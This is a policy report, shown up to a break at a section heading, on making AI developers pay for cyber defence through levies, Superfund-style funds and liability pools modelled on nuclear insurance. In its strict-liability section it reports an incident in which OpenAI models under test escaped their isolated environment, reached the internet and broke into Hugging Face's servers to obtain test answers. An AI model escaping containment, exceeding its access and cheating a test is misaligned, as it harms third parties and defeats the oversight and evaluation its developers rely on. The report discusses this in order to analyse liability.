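# Making AI developers pay for society's defences: levies, polluter-pays funds and liability pools

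## Why AI developers might be asked to pay for society's defences

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their models write software, help with laboratory research and search code for weaknesses, and some of the same abilities could help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous pathogen. As these abilities spread, society needs more resilience, meaning the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harms that widely available AI makes possible. Resilience requires people to patch software, watch for new outbreaks and restore systems after an attack, and most of the people who do this work have no connection to the developers.

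Several proposals would shift part of the cost of society's defences to AI developers. Some rely on a levy, which is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms, with the proceeds used for a stated purpose. Others rely on liability law or on developers' goodwill. Critics doubt that developers have any special obligation to pay. A case from 2026 illustrates the dispute.

### The Mythos case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also ran it on open-source software, code that anyone may read, copy and build into their own products, usually for free. Many of the people who maintain such code are volunteers. Anthropic said the model's early finds included a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers,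 that would have let an attacker with an ordinary user's access take complete control of a machine. The kernel's maintainers have since fixed the flaws.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched. The reported flaws include some found by its other Claude models. It also had a list of almost 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent of those checked as real.

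Each security report makes work for a project's maintainers, who must at least read it. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free tool for moving data across the internet that is built into phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Then, on 5 November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers spent days sorting them. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that five were real vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three described no problem, and the suggested fix in the last would have created the vulnerability it claimed to remove. The project had signed up for the service, and Stenberg thought the reports were good, though "way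 too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Other projects had no choice about receiving more reports. The team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine, for *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

After maintainers read a report, they have to fix the flaw. A serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. A severe enough flaw also disrupts a project's other plans. In October curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one severe vulnerability, and Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced fixes for 21 lesser ones alongside it.

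A finished patch protects nobody until the operators (the companies and public bodies that run the software) install it. They have to test it first because it can break something that worked before. Tuskira, a security firm whose study appears in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), puts testing at two to six weeks for ordinary components, and the time from private report to installed fix at three to five months. The second figure is an estimate based on the structure of the process, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Sometimes operators can't tell who is responsible for an update. IT staff at a large American power company found an outdated copy of curl's library on their Windows machines and asked Stenberg to update it. He couldn't, because another application had put the file there and only that application's developer could safely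 replace it.

The total cost becomes large when many organisations share a component. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* reported that IBM and Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in one widely used Java tool. They estimated that it would affect 285,000 applications and take 5.7 million hours of engineering to fix, at a cost of $712.5 million, or 20 hours per application at $125 an hour. The 20 hours are more plausible than the total, which is probably on the high side because both companies sell help with this kind of work and the model assumes that every organisation fixes the problem separately.

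This is urgent because attackers can use similar models. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic's security team used Mythos to turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Operators who need a month to test a patch used to face only modest risk during that time, but the risk is now greater. In CSIS's *Who Pays?*, Emma Surnow expects small firms and firms outside the United States to suffer most, since they have the fewest security staff and the least access to the best models.

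### External costs and shared benefits

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it and is left out of the price. For example, smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing, but the price of the factory's goods doesn't cover the laundry. Solove (2026), in *AI’s Tax on Society*, criticises AI in general on these grounds, and counts higher utility bills and depleted water among the costs that AI companies push onto everyone else.

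The hours that OpenSSL's team and the power company's engineers spend fit the definition, though less neatly than smoke does. Programmers had introduced the flaws before Mythos existed, in some cases decades earlier, and the flaws did little harm while finding them took a rare expert many weeks. Once AI made them much easier to find, fixing them became urgent, so the programmers' mistakes and the new capability caused the cost together. Calling the cost external identifies who bears it without settling who is to blame.

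Benefits can be external too. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, which attackers can no longer use. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, expects AI to favour defenders in the long run and attackers in the short run, partly because many systems never receive patches. If he is right, the developers' net effect on everyone else might be positive over a decade but harmful in the earlier years, mainly to maintainers and to operators who patch slowly. He also points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, had comparable abilities, and that a company named Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. A charge on Anthropic alone would therefore miss other developers whose models contribute to the same problem.

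A second reason to expect too little defence is unrelated to AI. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. A lighthouse is one example, because its beam guides every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. A patch to curl is another. Apple has shipped curl with its computers for 25 years, as it is entitled to, but according to Stenberg it has never sponsored the project or become a customer. In July 2026 the maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports while continuing to serve paying customers. That might have pushed some worried companies to sign a support contract, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, though the result would have been the same if each was waiting for somebody else to pay.

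Much of defence isn't a public good, however. A bank that hardens its own network keeps most of the benefit, so it has good reason to pay for the protection itself. The argument for collective funding is strongest for things everyone shares, such as widely used code or early warning of an epidemic, and much weaker for one company's firewall.

Two further ideas, which people often confuse, turn these observations into a claim on developers. A corrective charge, also called a Pigouvian charge after the economist Arthur Pigou, is meant to change behaviour by setting a price on an activity equal to the harm that each further unit does to others. A carbon tax is one, if its rate per tonne matches the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a model immediately, and that the release would force other people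 to make $150 million of emergency repairs. Waiting three months would reduce the developer's earnings to $80 million but give maintainers time to prepare, cutting the repairs to $60 million. Without a charge, the developer releases immediately because that earns more. With a charge equal to the harm, it would lose $50 million by releasing immediately but gain $20 million by waiting, so it waits. The charge has this effect however the government spends the proceeds.

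Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a hazard should pay to prevent and repair its harm. A chemical plant, for example, pays both for the filters that keep solvents out of a river and for the clean-up after a spill. A charge can follow this principle without giving developers a reason to take more care. If the law made each developer pay a fixed sum every year towards patching, a careless developer would owe as much as a careful one. Applying the principle also requires identifying the polluter. For a flaw in an old software library, the candidates include the programmers who wrote it, the vendor that shipped it, the operator that never updated it, the developer whose model made it easy to find and the criminal who exploited it.

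### What a payment is for

Money from AI developers could serve four purposes, and a charge that suits one may not suit another. It could fund defences before harm occurs, for instance by paying software maintainers to work through security reports. It could compensate victims afterwards, such as patients whose hospital records were stolen. It could cover the cost of regulators, as banks in many countries pay fees to their supervisors. Or it could share the profits of AI more widely.

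That last purpose has attracted much of the public attention. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to secure "the public's standing as a co-owner ...". The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won’t make Australia an AI nation* proposes a related measure, a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenues of AI providers and data-centre operators to fund national computing and research. Neither plan has much to do with defence. A tax that redistributes profits should presumably rise with profits, whereas a charge for defence should rise with the hazard. A very profitable company whose models endangered nobody would therefore owe a large redistributive tax but no defence charge. The rest of this report covers proposals for defence and compensation, and considers regulators' fees where a law already charges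 developers. The redistribution of AI profits is a separate debate.

### Who pays now

The most visible costs now fall on operators, in staff time and in losses when a patch comes too late. Lawsuits often add to these costs, and CSIS notes that they typically target the attacked company. After thieves stole data from Change Healthcare, for example, several government bodies sued the company for failing to protect its customers' information. US law has not settled whether the maker of the faulty software, or the developer of a model that helped the attacker, is liable.

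Software makers pay too. IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find and patch flaws, and the security company Chainguard committed $50 million, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. Part of that money is ordinary investment, because these businesses have customers to keep. Volunteers do the work for open-source code that has no company behind it. In a survey of 23 critical projects described in Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, 11 have only one or two maintainers, and funding is scarce. Taxpayers contribute through public programmes, such as the £90 million for smaller British firms in the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.

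AI developers already pay something towards these defences. In March 2026 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with the flood of reports. The Atlantic Council calls this a genuine start but wants the companies behind the flood to do more. The developers accept in principle that they should contribute. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, divides the work among all organisations, security companies, governments and frontier AI companies. It asks the frontier AI companies for "significant funding" but gives no figure.

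People disagree about how large that share should be and whether developers should be compelled to pay it. Some would legally require frontier developers to pay into an industry fund that buys defence in advance, modelled on Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic sites. Others would make developers liable for the damage their models cause, even without proof of carelessness, and have the whole industry jointly cover damages too large for one company. A third group trusts developers and the foundations linked to them to provide defence voluntarily. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this purpose when Zaremba set out its plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*. A fourth group opposes any special charge on AI developers. They argue that software flaws are the responsibility of whoever wrote the code, that rivals and freely downloadable models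 will soon offer the same abilities, and that taxpayers and the owners of the systems under attack should be responsible for defence against criminals and hostile states.

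## The case for an industry-financed fund on the model of Superfund

A standing fund takes money from an industry every year and spends it on prevention or repair as needs arise. Its main advantage over the courts is speed. A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm, but only after somebody has suffered it, found a defendant and won, and by then the emergency may be over. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued two oil companies in 2018 for part of the cost of floods, wildfires and drought. Eight years later no jury had heard the case, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). The curl maintainers who received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email needed help that week. A standing fund could have hired people to sort through the claims without first deciding who was to blame.

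A fund can also pay for losses that nobody else will cover. Many large losses include an orphan share, the part victims cannot recover because they cannot find, sue or collect from the party responsible. Most victims cannot reach a ransomware gang abroad, and a start-up that published a dangerous model and then went bankrupt has no money left to pay them. Courts can do little in such cases, so the victims bear the cost. An industry fund spreads those losses across the firms that profit from the technology.

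Charging the industry also puts the cost of defence on the activity that causes it. Developers would probably pass some of the charge on to customers, so heavy users would pay more towards defence than taxpayers who never use AI.

### Frazier's AI Superfund

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, applied the idea to AI in October 2024. His model, in *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024), was a new Vermont law that bills oil companies for the damage climate change does to the state. He argued that AI labs, and large companies that hurry to adopt AI, knowingly create costs for the public. A lab can hold back a model that is likely to help attackers, and an employer can introduce AI gradually. If they go ahead anyway, he argued, they should help pay for the recovery.

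He gave two examples. In one, cyberattacks rise over five years and investigators trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI. The developers of those models would then owe part of what governments had spent on recovering from the attacks. In the other, economists work out which companies' use of AI caused the most unemployment, and those companies help to pay for retraining and family support. (The second example has little to do with defence.)

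Frazier thought dividing the bill might be easier than people expect, because a handful of companies dominate the market. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses), some with more than 100 million monthly users. He also answered the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay. Carmakers aren't liable for crashes that drivers alone cause, but they are liable for defective cars, sometimes even to strangers those cars injure. In his view, a lab that can't make a model resistant to serious misuse shouldn't release it. The comparison with cars works for a model that ignores its own safeguards, but it is weaker for one that finds security flaws, because the ability that helps an attacker also helped Mozilla repair Firefox and is hard to call a defect.

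Despite its name, Frazier's scheme would collect money after the harm, from companies whose contribution to it had been measured, so it would be slower than a standing fund. He acknowledged that it depends on assigning the costs fairly and accurately, which he called "a big if", and he advised other states to watch how Vermont fared. The original Superfund, by contrast, raised money in advance through taxes and had separate liability rules.

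### How the 1980 law works

In the 1940s and 1950s, a landfill at Love Canal, in New York State, took in more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. State investigators later found high concentrations of dangerous chemicals in the air and soil. President Carter declared a state of emergency in 1978, and the area's 900 residents had to move. Greenstone and Gallagher (2005), in *Does Hazardous Waste Matter*, describe how the episode built support for the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, known as Superfund.

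Congress first taxed crude oil, imported petroleum products and 42 chemical feedstocks, the raw materials for many other chemicals. Taxing feedstocks was efficient because it reached a large part of the chemical industry through a short list of substances. In 1986 Congress added taxes on imported chemical products and a small tax on the income of larger corporations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025), the taxes on oil and chemicals rested on the premise that these were common sources of contamination. The income tax applied to any corporation above a threshold, including those that had never handled anything hazardous.

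The proceeds went into a trust fund, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to clean up sites where no responsible party can afford to. The agency scored the worst sites from 0 to 100 to decide where to start. The score depended mainly on how toxic the chemicals were, how likely they were to reach people through water or air, and how many people lived nearby. Until 1995, any site that scored 28.5 or more went on the National Priorities List, and only sites on that list can receive long-term cleanup from the fund. The EPA then studies the contamination, chooses a remedy and oversees the work, which generally takes many years. It can also pay for a quicker, more limited removal at any site that poses an urgent danger.

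Where the EPA can find a company with money, it relies on liability instead. This liability is retroactive, so a company can owe money for waste it dumped legally before 1980. It is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove carelessness. It is also generally joint and several, so any one of the responsible parties can owe the whole bill. Suppose three companies dumped equal amounts of solvent at a site that costs $30 million to clean, and two of them have since gone bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the survivor would pay $10 million and the other $20 million would be an orphan share, with no company left to pay it. Under joint and several liability, the government can demand all $30 million from the survivor, including the orphan share. The trust fund pays for sites where no responsible company is still solvent.

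A refinery owes the same Superfund tax per barrel however it handles its waste, so only the threat of liability gives it a reason to be careful, at least with waste it has yet to dump. Supporters of the taxes reply that the taxes raise money from firms while they are still solvent, including some that may later leave a contaminated site and no money to clean it up. Critics point out that a company that pays for its own cleanup can still owe the tax, and so pay more than the cost of the harm it caused.

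### The lapse and return of the taxes

Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995. The EPA had spent the last of the tax money by the end of fiscal year 2003. After that, general taxpayers supplied most of the annual budget, supplemented by fines, interest and money recovered from polluters. By 2005 the federal government had spent about $35 billion on cleanups, and work remained incomplete at roughly half of the nearly 1,600 listed sites. Congress reinstated the taxes on chemicals and oil through the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

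| Tax | Rate in 1995 | Rate on its return | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil and imported petroleum products | 9.7 cents a barrel | 16.4 cents a barrel from January 2023, then rising with inflation | None |
| Chemical feedstocks | $0.22 to $4.87 a ton | $0.44 to $9.74 a ton from July 2022 | End of 2031 |
| Corporate income above $2 million | 0.12 per cent | Congress repealed this tax in 2014 | – |

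The new taxes have raised much less than the government expected. The budget for 2024 forecast about $2.5 billion from both, but the following year's budget put the figure at about $1.2 billion. Nearly all of the shortfall was in the chemicals tax, which raised $473 million against a forecast of $1.69 billion. Importers owe that tax on any listed substance in which taxable chemicals make up more than a fifth of the weight or value, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this proportion can be hard to establish.

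The $1.2 billion was also close to what Congress had been appropriating for the programme each year before the taxes returned, so at first the industry's money mostly replaced taxpayers' money. Much of the programme's growth in those years came from a one-off transfer of $3.5 billion from general revenue under the 2021 law. The EPA (2025) reports that it began new cleanup projects at 22 sites in 2023 and planned 25 more for 2024. Another law, passed in December 2022, let the agency use each year's tax receipts without waiting for Congress to approve the spending, which removes one way the money could run out again. The government expected $2.17 billion for 2025, but its previous forecast gives reason for caution.

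The 27 years without taxes are probably the most important part of this history for an AI fund. The contaminated sites remained after the taxes expired, so other people paid for the cleanup or it was delayed. A levy on AI developers with an expiry date would lapse unless Congress renewed it, and the developers would have had years to lobby against renewal.

### What the money bought

Many of Superfund's critics thought that too much of the money went to lawyers. Economists at RAND, an American research institute, examined spending by insurers and very large industrial firms, separating cleanup from transaction costs, meaning the cost of settling who owes what. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) found that the share spent on transaction costs varied a great deal from site to site. *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon, 1994) used RAND's earlier work to estimate the total.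 Transaction costs made up 32 per cent of what responsible companies had spent by 1991, and 88 per cent of what insurers paid out between 1986 and 1989. Together they came to about $4 billion, or 36 per cent of the roughly $11.3 billion spent.

The money went on several overlapping disputes. Companies argued with the EPA about how clean a site had to be, with one another about their shares, and with their insurers about who would reimburse them. Insurers then turned to their reinsurers, and local residents sometimes opposed the remedy or sued over injuries. In 1994 Congress considered a bill that would have set standard procedures for dividing costs and created a fund to settle the insurance disputes, but it did not pass, according to GAO's *Superfund Legal Expenses*.

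The 36 per cent overstates the long-run problem, because the legal work on a site comes early and most of the cleanup comes later. Dixon expected a final share of 23 to 31 per cent. Two years earlier, Dixon had written in a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Gore's Views on the Environment*, that there was "no compelling evidence" that such costs were overwhelming Superfund. Even so, losing a quarter of the money to disputes is expensive, and nearly all of these disputes arose from liability. A tax per barrel leaves much less to dispute. RAND's figures are therefore a much stronger objection to an AI scheme that has to decide whose model helped with which attack than to one that charges every large developer by a simple formula.

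It is hard to tell whether the cleanups were worth their cost, because listed sites are the most polluted in the country and tend to be in poorer places. Greenstone and Gallagher addressed this problem by studying the EPA's first list. The agency had scored 690 sites but had money for only 400, so it set the cutoff at 28.5 after the scoring was done. The scores were rough, so a site just below the cutoff was probably about as dangerous as one just above it. They compared neighbourhoods around sites on either side of the cutoff between 1980 and 2000. Listing a site made no detectable difference to house prices, rents, the number of homes or the kinds of people who lived nearby. A cleanup cost $43 million on average, and the local benefits appeared to be much smaller.

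Comparing listed sites with the rest of the country, as earlier researchers had done, gave the opposite answer, that property values rose by more than the costs. But that method also produced several puzzling results, so the comparison around the cut-off deserves more trust, though it too has limits. Duke University's *The Benefits of Cleaning Superfund Sites* warns that simple house-price methods can mislead when a cleanup is large relative to the local market, or when people move in response to it. House prices can also reflect only the benefits that buyers know about.

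Some of the benefits may be invisible to homebuyers. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, Currie, Greenstone and Moretti studied about 620,000 births within five kilometres of 154 sites in five states that the EPA cleaned up between 1989 and 2003. They compared mothers who lived within two kilometres of a site with those two to five kilometres away, before and after the cleanup. Near the sites, congenital anomalies fell by 20 to 25 per cent, or two to three cases per 1,000 births from about 12. No homebuyer could notice a change of that size, so the finding is compatible with flat house prices.

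The other results were less clear. Low birth weight didn't change, and the evidence on premature births was weak. Infant deaths fell by 4.5 per 1,000 births around the most dangerous third of sites, but the overall rate there was only 7.4, and Currie and colleagues considered the estimate too large. They also put the cost of cleanup at about $117,000 for each anomaly averted. This appears to be a mistake, because their figures of about $4 billion and 231 cases work out at more than $17 million each. The true cost per case should be lower, since cleaned ground also protects children born after the study ended. The calculation also leaves out every other benefit of cleanup.

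Together, the two studies suggest that Superfund produced benefits but was perhaps poor value for money. One reason may be that the EPA ranked sites by hazard alone, without considering what each million dollars would achieve. An AI fund that always spent first on the most frightening threat could make the same mistake.

### Billing oil companies for past emissions

Vermont passed the first climate superfund law in 2024, a year after catastrophic summer floods, and New York followed later that year. Both laws impose strict liability on companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases over a set period. Vermont intends to spend the money it collects on adapting to climate change, for instance with better storm drains, sewage plants and roads, according to WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026).

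New York fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years and told officials to divide it among companies according to their share of emissions between 2000 and 2024. If the companies had together accounted for 200 billion tons, for example, one responsible for 10 billion would owe 5 per cent, or $3.75 billion. Vermont instead set out to add up the damage first. Neither law taxes current production, so a company that doubled its output now would owe no more. New York argued in court that its law wouldn't affect future production, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026). The law therefore applies the polluter-pays principle and isn't a corrective charge.

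Two federal judges have since struck down New York's law. Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for 22 states and several business groups on 31 August 2026, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled for the federal government on 23 September and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. According to The Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026), they held that pollution that crosses state borders is a federal matter and that the Clean Air Act gives states no authority to charge for it. New York replied that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating anything. Both judges rejected this because a federal appeals court had already turned down a very similar claim by New York City in 2021. They also held that charging companies for emissions abroad would interfere with foreign policy.

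New York filed its appeals on 23 October. Vermont's law was still in force after the second ruling, while a federal court considered two challenges to it, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026). The New York rulings don't bind that court, but Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* (2026) points out that the 2021 appeals decision does, which makes Vermont's position difficult. The Supreme Court heard the Boulder case on 5 October, with eight justices because Samuel Alito had withdrawn. A broad ruling for the oil companies could damage both states' laws, but a four-four tie would let Boulder's suit go ahead. The decision was still pending on 20 November, according to Andrée, Christensen and Paul's *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (2026). A similar bill is before Minnesota's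 legislature, and lawmakers in Washington State and Connecticut plan their own, according to Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026).

An AI developer couldn't use the Clean Air Act as a defence, so a state AI fund wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that nobody has ever thought only federal law can provide a remedy when somebody in California releases a computer virus that causes mass damage in Colorado. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reports that the oil companies' lawyer conceded that a person who acts in one state can sometimes face a suit under another state's law. But a developer that sells a model is a step removed from the person who releases the virus.

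A state that charges AI developers would still face other legal risks. The foreign-policy objection could arise again if the charge covered models that companies build or sell abroad, and Congress could pass an AI law that displaces state rules. Neither judge decided whether the Constitution allows a state to charge companies large sums for conduct that was legal at the time, which would matter for any AI charge on earlier models. A federal levy on future activity, like the one Congress enacted in 1980, would avoid most of these problems.

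### Where the comparison with pollution fails

An AI capability leaves nothing to measure that is comparable to toxic waste or greenhouse gases. Toxic waste stays in the ground, where an inspector can sample it, identify the solvent and look for the firms that used it. Greenhouse gases spread around the world, but a state can still estimate how much carbon each company's fuel contained, and a ton does the same damage whoever emitted it. But when criminals enter a hospital's network through an old flaw, the intrusion may look the same whether a person, a commercial model or a free model found the flaw.

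Frazier's proposed evidence doesn't fill this gap, because the number of models a company has released, or the number of people who use them, indicates the company's size. If the bill depended on the number of models, a company with ten harmless models would owe more than a company with one dangerous model. Any scheme that bills developers for particular harms would need a better rule for dividing the cost, and dividing it gets harder as more models gain the same capability.

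The hazard also changes over time, because attackers adapt when defences improve. A site that the EPA has cleaned usually stays clean, but software that was safe in March may need urgent repairs in June because a better model has come out. An AI fund would therefore need a steady income for as long as models keep improving, and a lapse like the expiry of the Superfund taxes in 1995 would do damage much faster.

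Superfund's taxes and priority list suit AI better than its liability rules do, because neither depended on tracing harm to a company. Congress taxed oil and 42 chemicals as a rough proxy for the industries that tended to produce contamination, and it could similarly tax frontier developers on some measure of their activity. The EPA could score a site before it knew who had polluted it. A software fund could likewise rank open-source components by the severity of their flaws and the number of systems that rely on them, regardless of which model found the flaws. People had referred more than 40,000 sites to the EPA by 1996, and the agency had put 1,552 on its priority list by the end of 2005. Anthropic's list of almost 38,000 possible flaws already provides raw material for a software list and needs the same kind of sorting.

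A fund that kept only these two parts would be quick and would avoid most of the disputes that RAND measured, but it would not reward care. Superfund relied on liability for that, and liability is the part of the law that is hardest to transfer to AI.

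## The case for strict liability backed by a shared pool

A levy charged by a simple formula gives developers little reason to take care. Strict liability would give them more, because a developer that prevented damage would have less to pay. One disaster could cost more than any developer owns, so some supporters of strict liability would add compulsory insurance or a liability pool, in which an industry's firms jointly cover what one of them can't pay. American nuclear plants have had both compulsory insurance and a pool for decades.

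### Paying for harm after it happens

A corrective tax works well only if the government can predict harm. Before the public has used a new model, officials would have to estimate how much damage it will do and how much each safeguard would prevent. Under liability, a court assesses the damage after it happens, and the developer, which knows its own model best, decides beforehand which safeguards are worth buying. If the developer finds a cheaper way to prevent attacks, it benefits without waiting for officials to revise a tax rate.

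If the developer buys insurance, the insurer still has to make a forecast, because it sets the premium in advance. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government could start by having insurers price hypothetical cases of the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to do for terrorist attacks.

A few disasters would be too large for any court to handle, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, therefore proposes letting people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024).

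In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A July 2026 break-in shows how hard that could be with AI. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that if a human employee had done this, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired and trained them well. The law doesn't treat a model as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI itself was careless. That may be difficult, because there are good reasons to test a model without its safeguards and OpenAI holds most of the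 evidence.

Courts are also likely to define carelessness narrowly, according to a post by the Institute for Law & AI. When a driver hits somebody, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether a lighter car than an SUV would have done less damage. With AI, a court would probably ask whether the developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a model at all. Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm resulting from the decision to build it too. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. American law already imposes strict liability on blasting for that reason.

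Even under strict liability, victims must prove which model harmed them. After Hugging Face was attacked, its investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model. They learned which model it was only because OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Criminals are unlikely to disclose which model they used.

Liability also does little for people who prevent harm. A volunteer who spends a weekend sorting security reports for curl has no obvious claim for damages. AI developers would pay for that work only if they expected it to save them more in lawsuits than it cost.

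### When a company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company has too little reason to take care or buy insurance, because it can never lose more than its own assets.

A developer with $20 billion in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance. It would reduce the expected damage from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so it is well worth the cost for society. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss from $200 million a year to $100 million. The developer therefore saves money by not adopting the safeguard. If the accident then happens, $80 billion of the victims' losses go uncompensated.

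Compulsory insurance could fix this. If the developer had to insure against the whole $100 billion, and the insurer could check for the safeguard, installing it would save the developer about $500 million a year in premiums.

A pool works less directly. If rivals had to cover the missing $80 billion, the developer's calculation would stay the same, but the safeguard would reduce the rivals' expected losses by $400 million a year. They would have good reason to press for it, or even pay for it themselves. The pool therefore depends on rivals being able to see and influence what the developer is doing.

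### How the nuclear pool works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage companies to build nuclear plants and to ensure compensation for accident victims. Electricity companies and reactor suppliers had been unwilling to risk unlimited claims. The act capped their liability, and in 1966 Congress added strict liability for major accidents, according to Winston & Strawn's *The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (2013).

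The act makes the plant's operator responsible for all damages that courts award to the public. Lawyers call this channelling, and it means victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the reactor's designer or the supplier of a faulty valve was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compensation for nuclear accidents. The operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage is greater, the operators of all large reactors share the rest equally through retrospective premiums, which they owe only after an accident. A $10 billion accident, for example, would leave $9.5 billion after insurance, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors in the pool. Operators pay at most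 $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims would wait just over four years to be paid in full.

The act caps the retrospective premium at about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5 per cent. Both layers together can pay up to about $16.3 billion for one accident. Beyond that the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the same amounts for 2025 and puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at $1.1 million a year. The pool consists of 94 operating reactors and one closed reactor in California. There were still 94 licensed reactors in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

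Price-Anderson has been more durable than the Superfund taxes. Congress has extended it five times, most recently in 2024, when it allowed new reactors to join until the end of 2065. Existing reactors keep their cover for as long as they operate, even if Congress lets the act expire.

The main test of the system came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who left the area, paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last of the litigation ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC, which was about half of what they had available.

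That was the largest payout in the act's history. No accident has used up the private insurance, so operators have never had to pay a retrospective premium. Insurers paid only $151 million in the act's first 43 years, according to the American Nuclear Society. This record is good evidence that insurers can help victims quickly after a modest accident, but not that the owners of 95 reactors would pay $158 million per reactor after a terrible one.

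The Fukushima disaster of 2011 suggests that the pool might be too small. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public at more than $90 billion. Liability for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be capped at $47.8 billion, so if the damage were as great, at least $42 billion of compensation would depend on Congress.

Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators would otherwise need much more insurance. Economists disagree about how much it is worth. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums operators were paying for limited cover, and put the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got roughly a tenth of that. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. For 95 reactors,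 ignoring inflation, the highest estimate comes to about $2.1 billion a year and the lowest to $57 million. The range is so wide mainly because severe accidents are too rare for anyone to know how likely they are. There would be even less evidence for valuing a similar limit for AI developers.

### Six firms instead of 95 reactors

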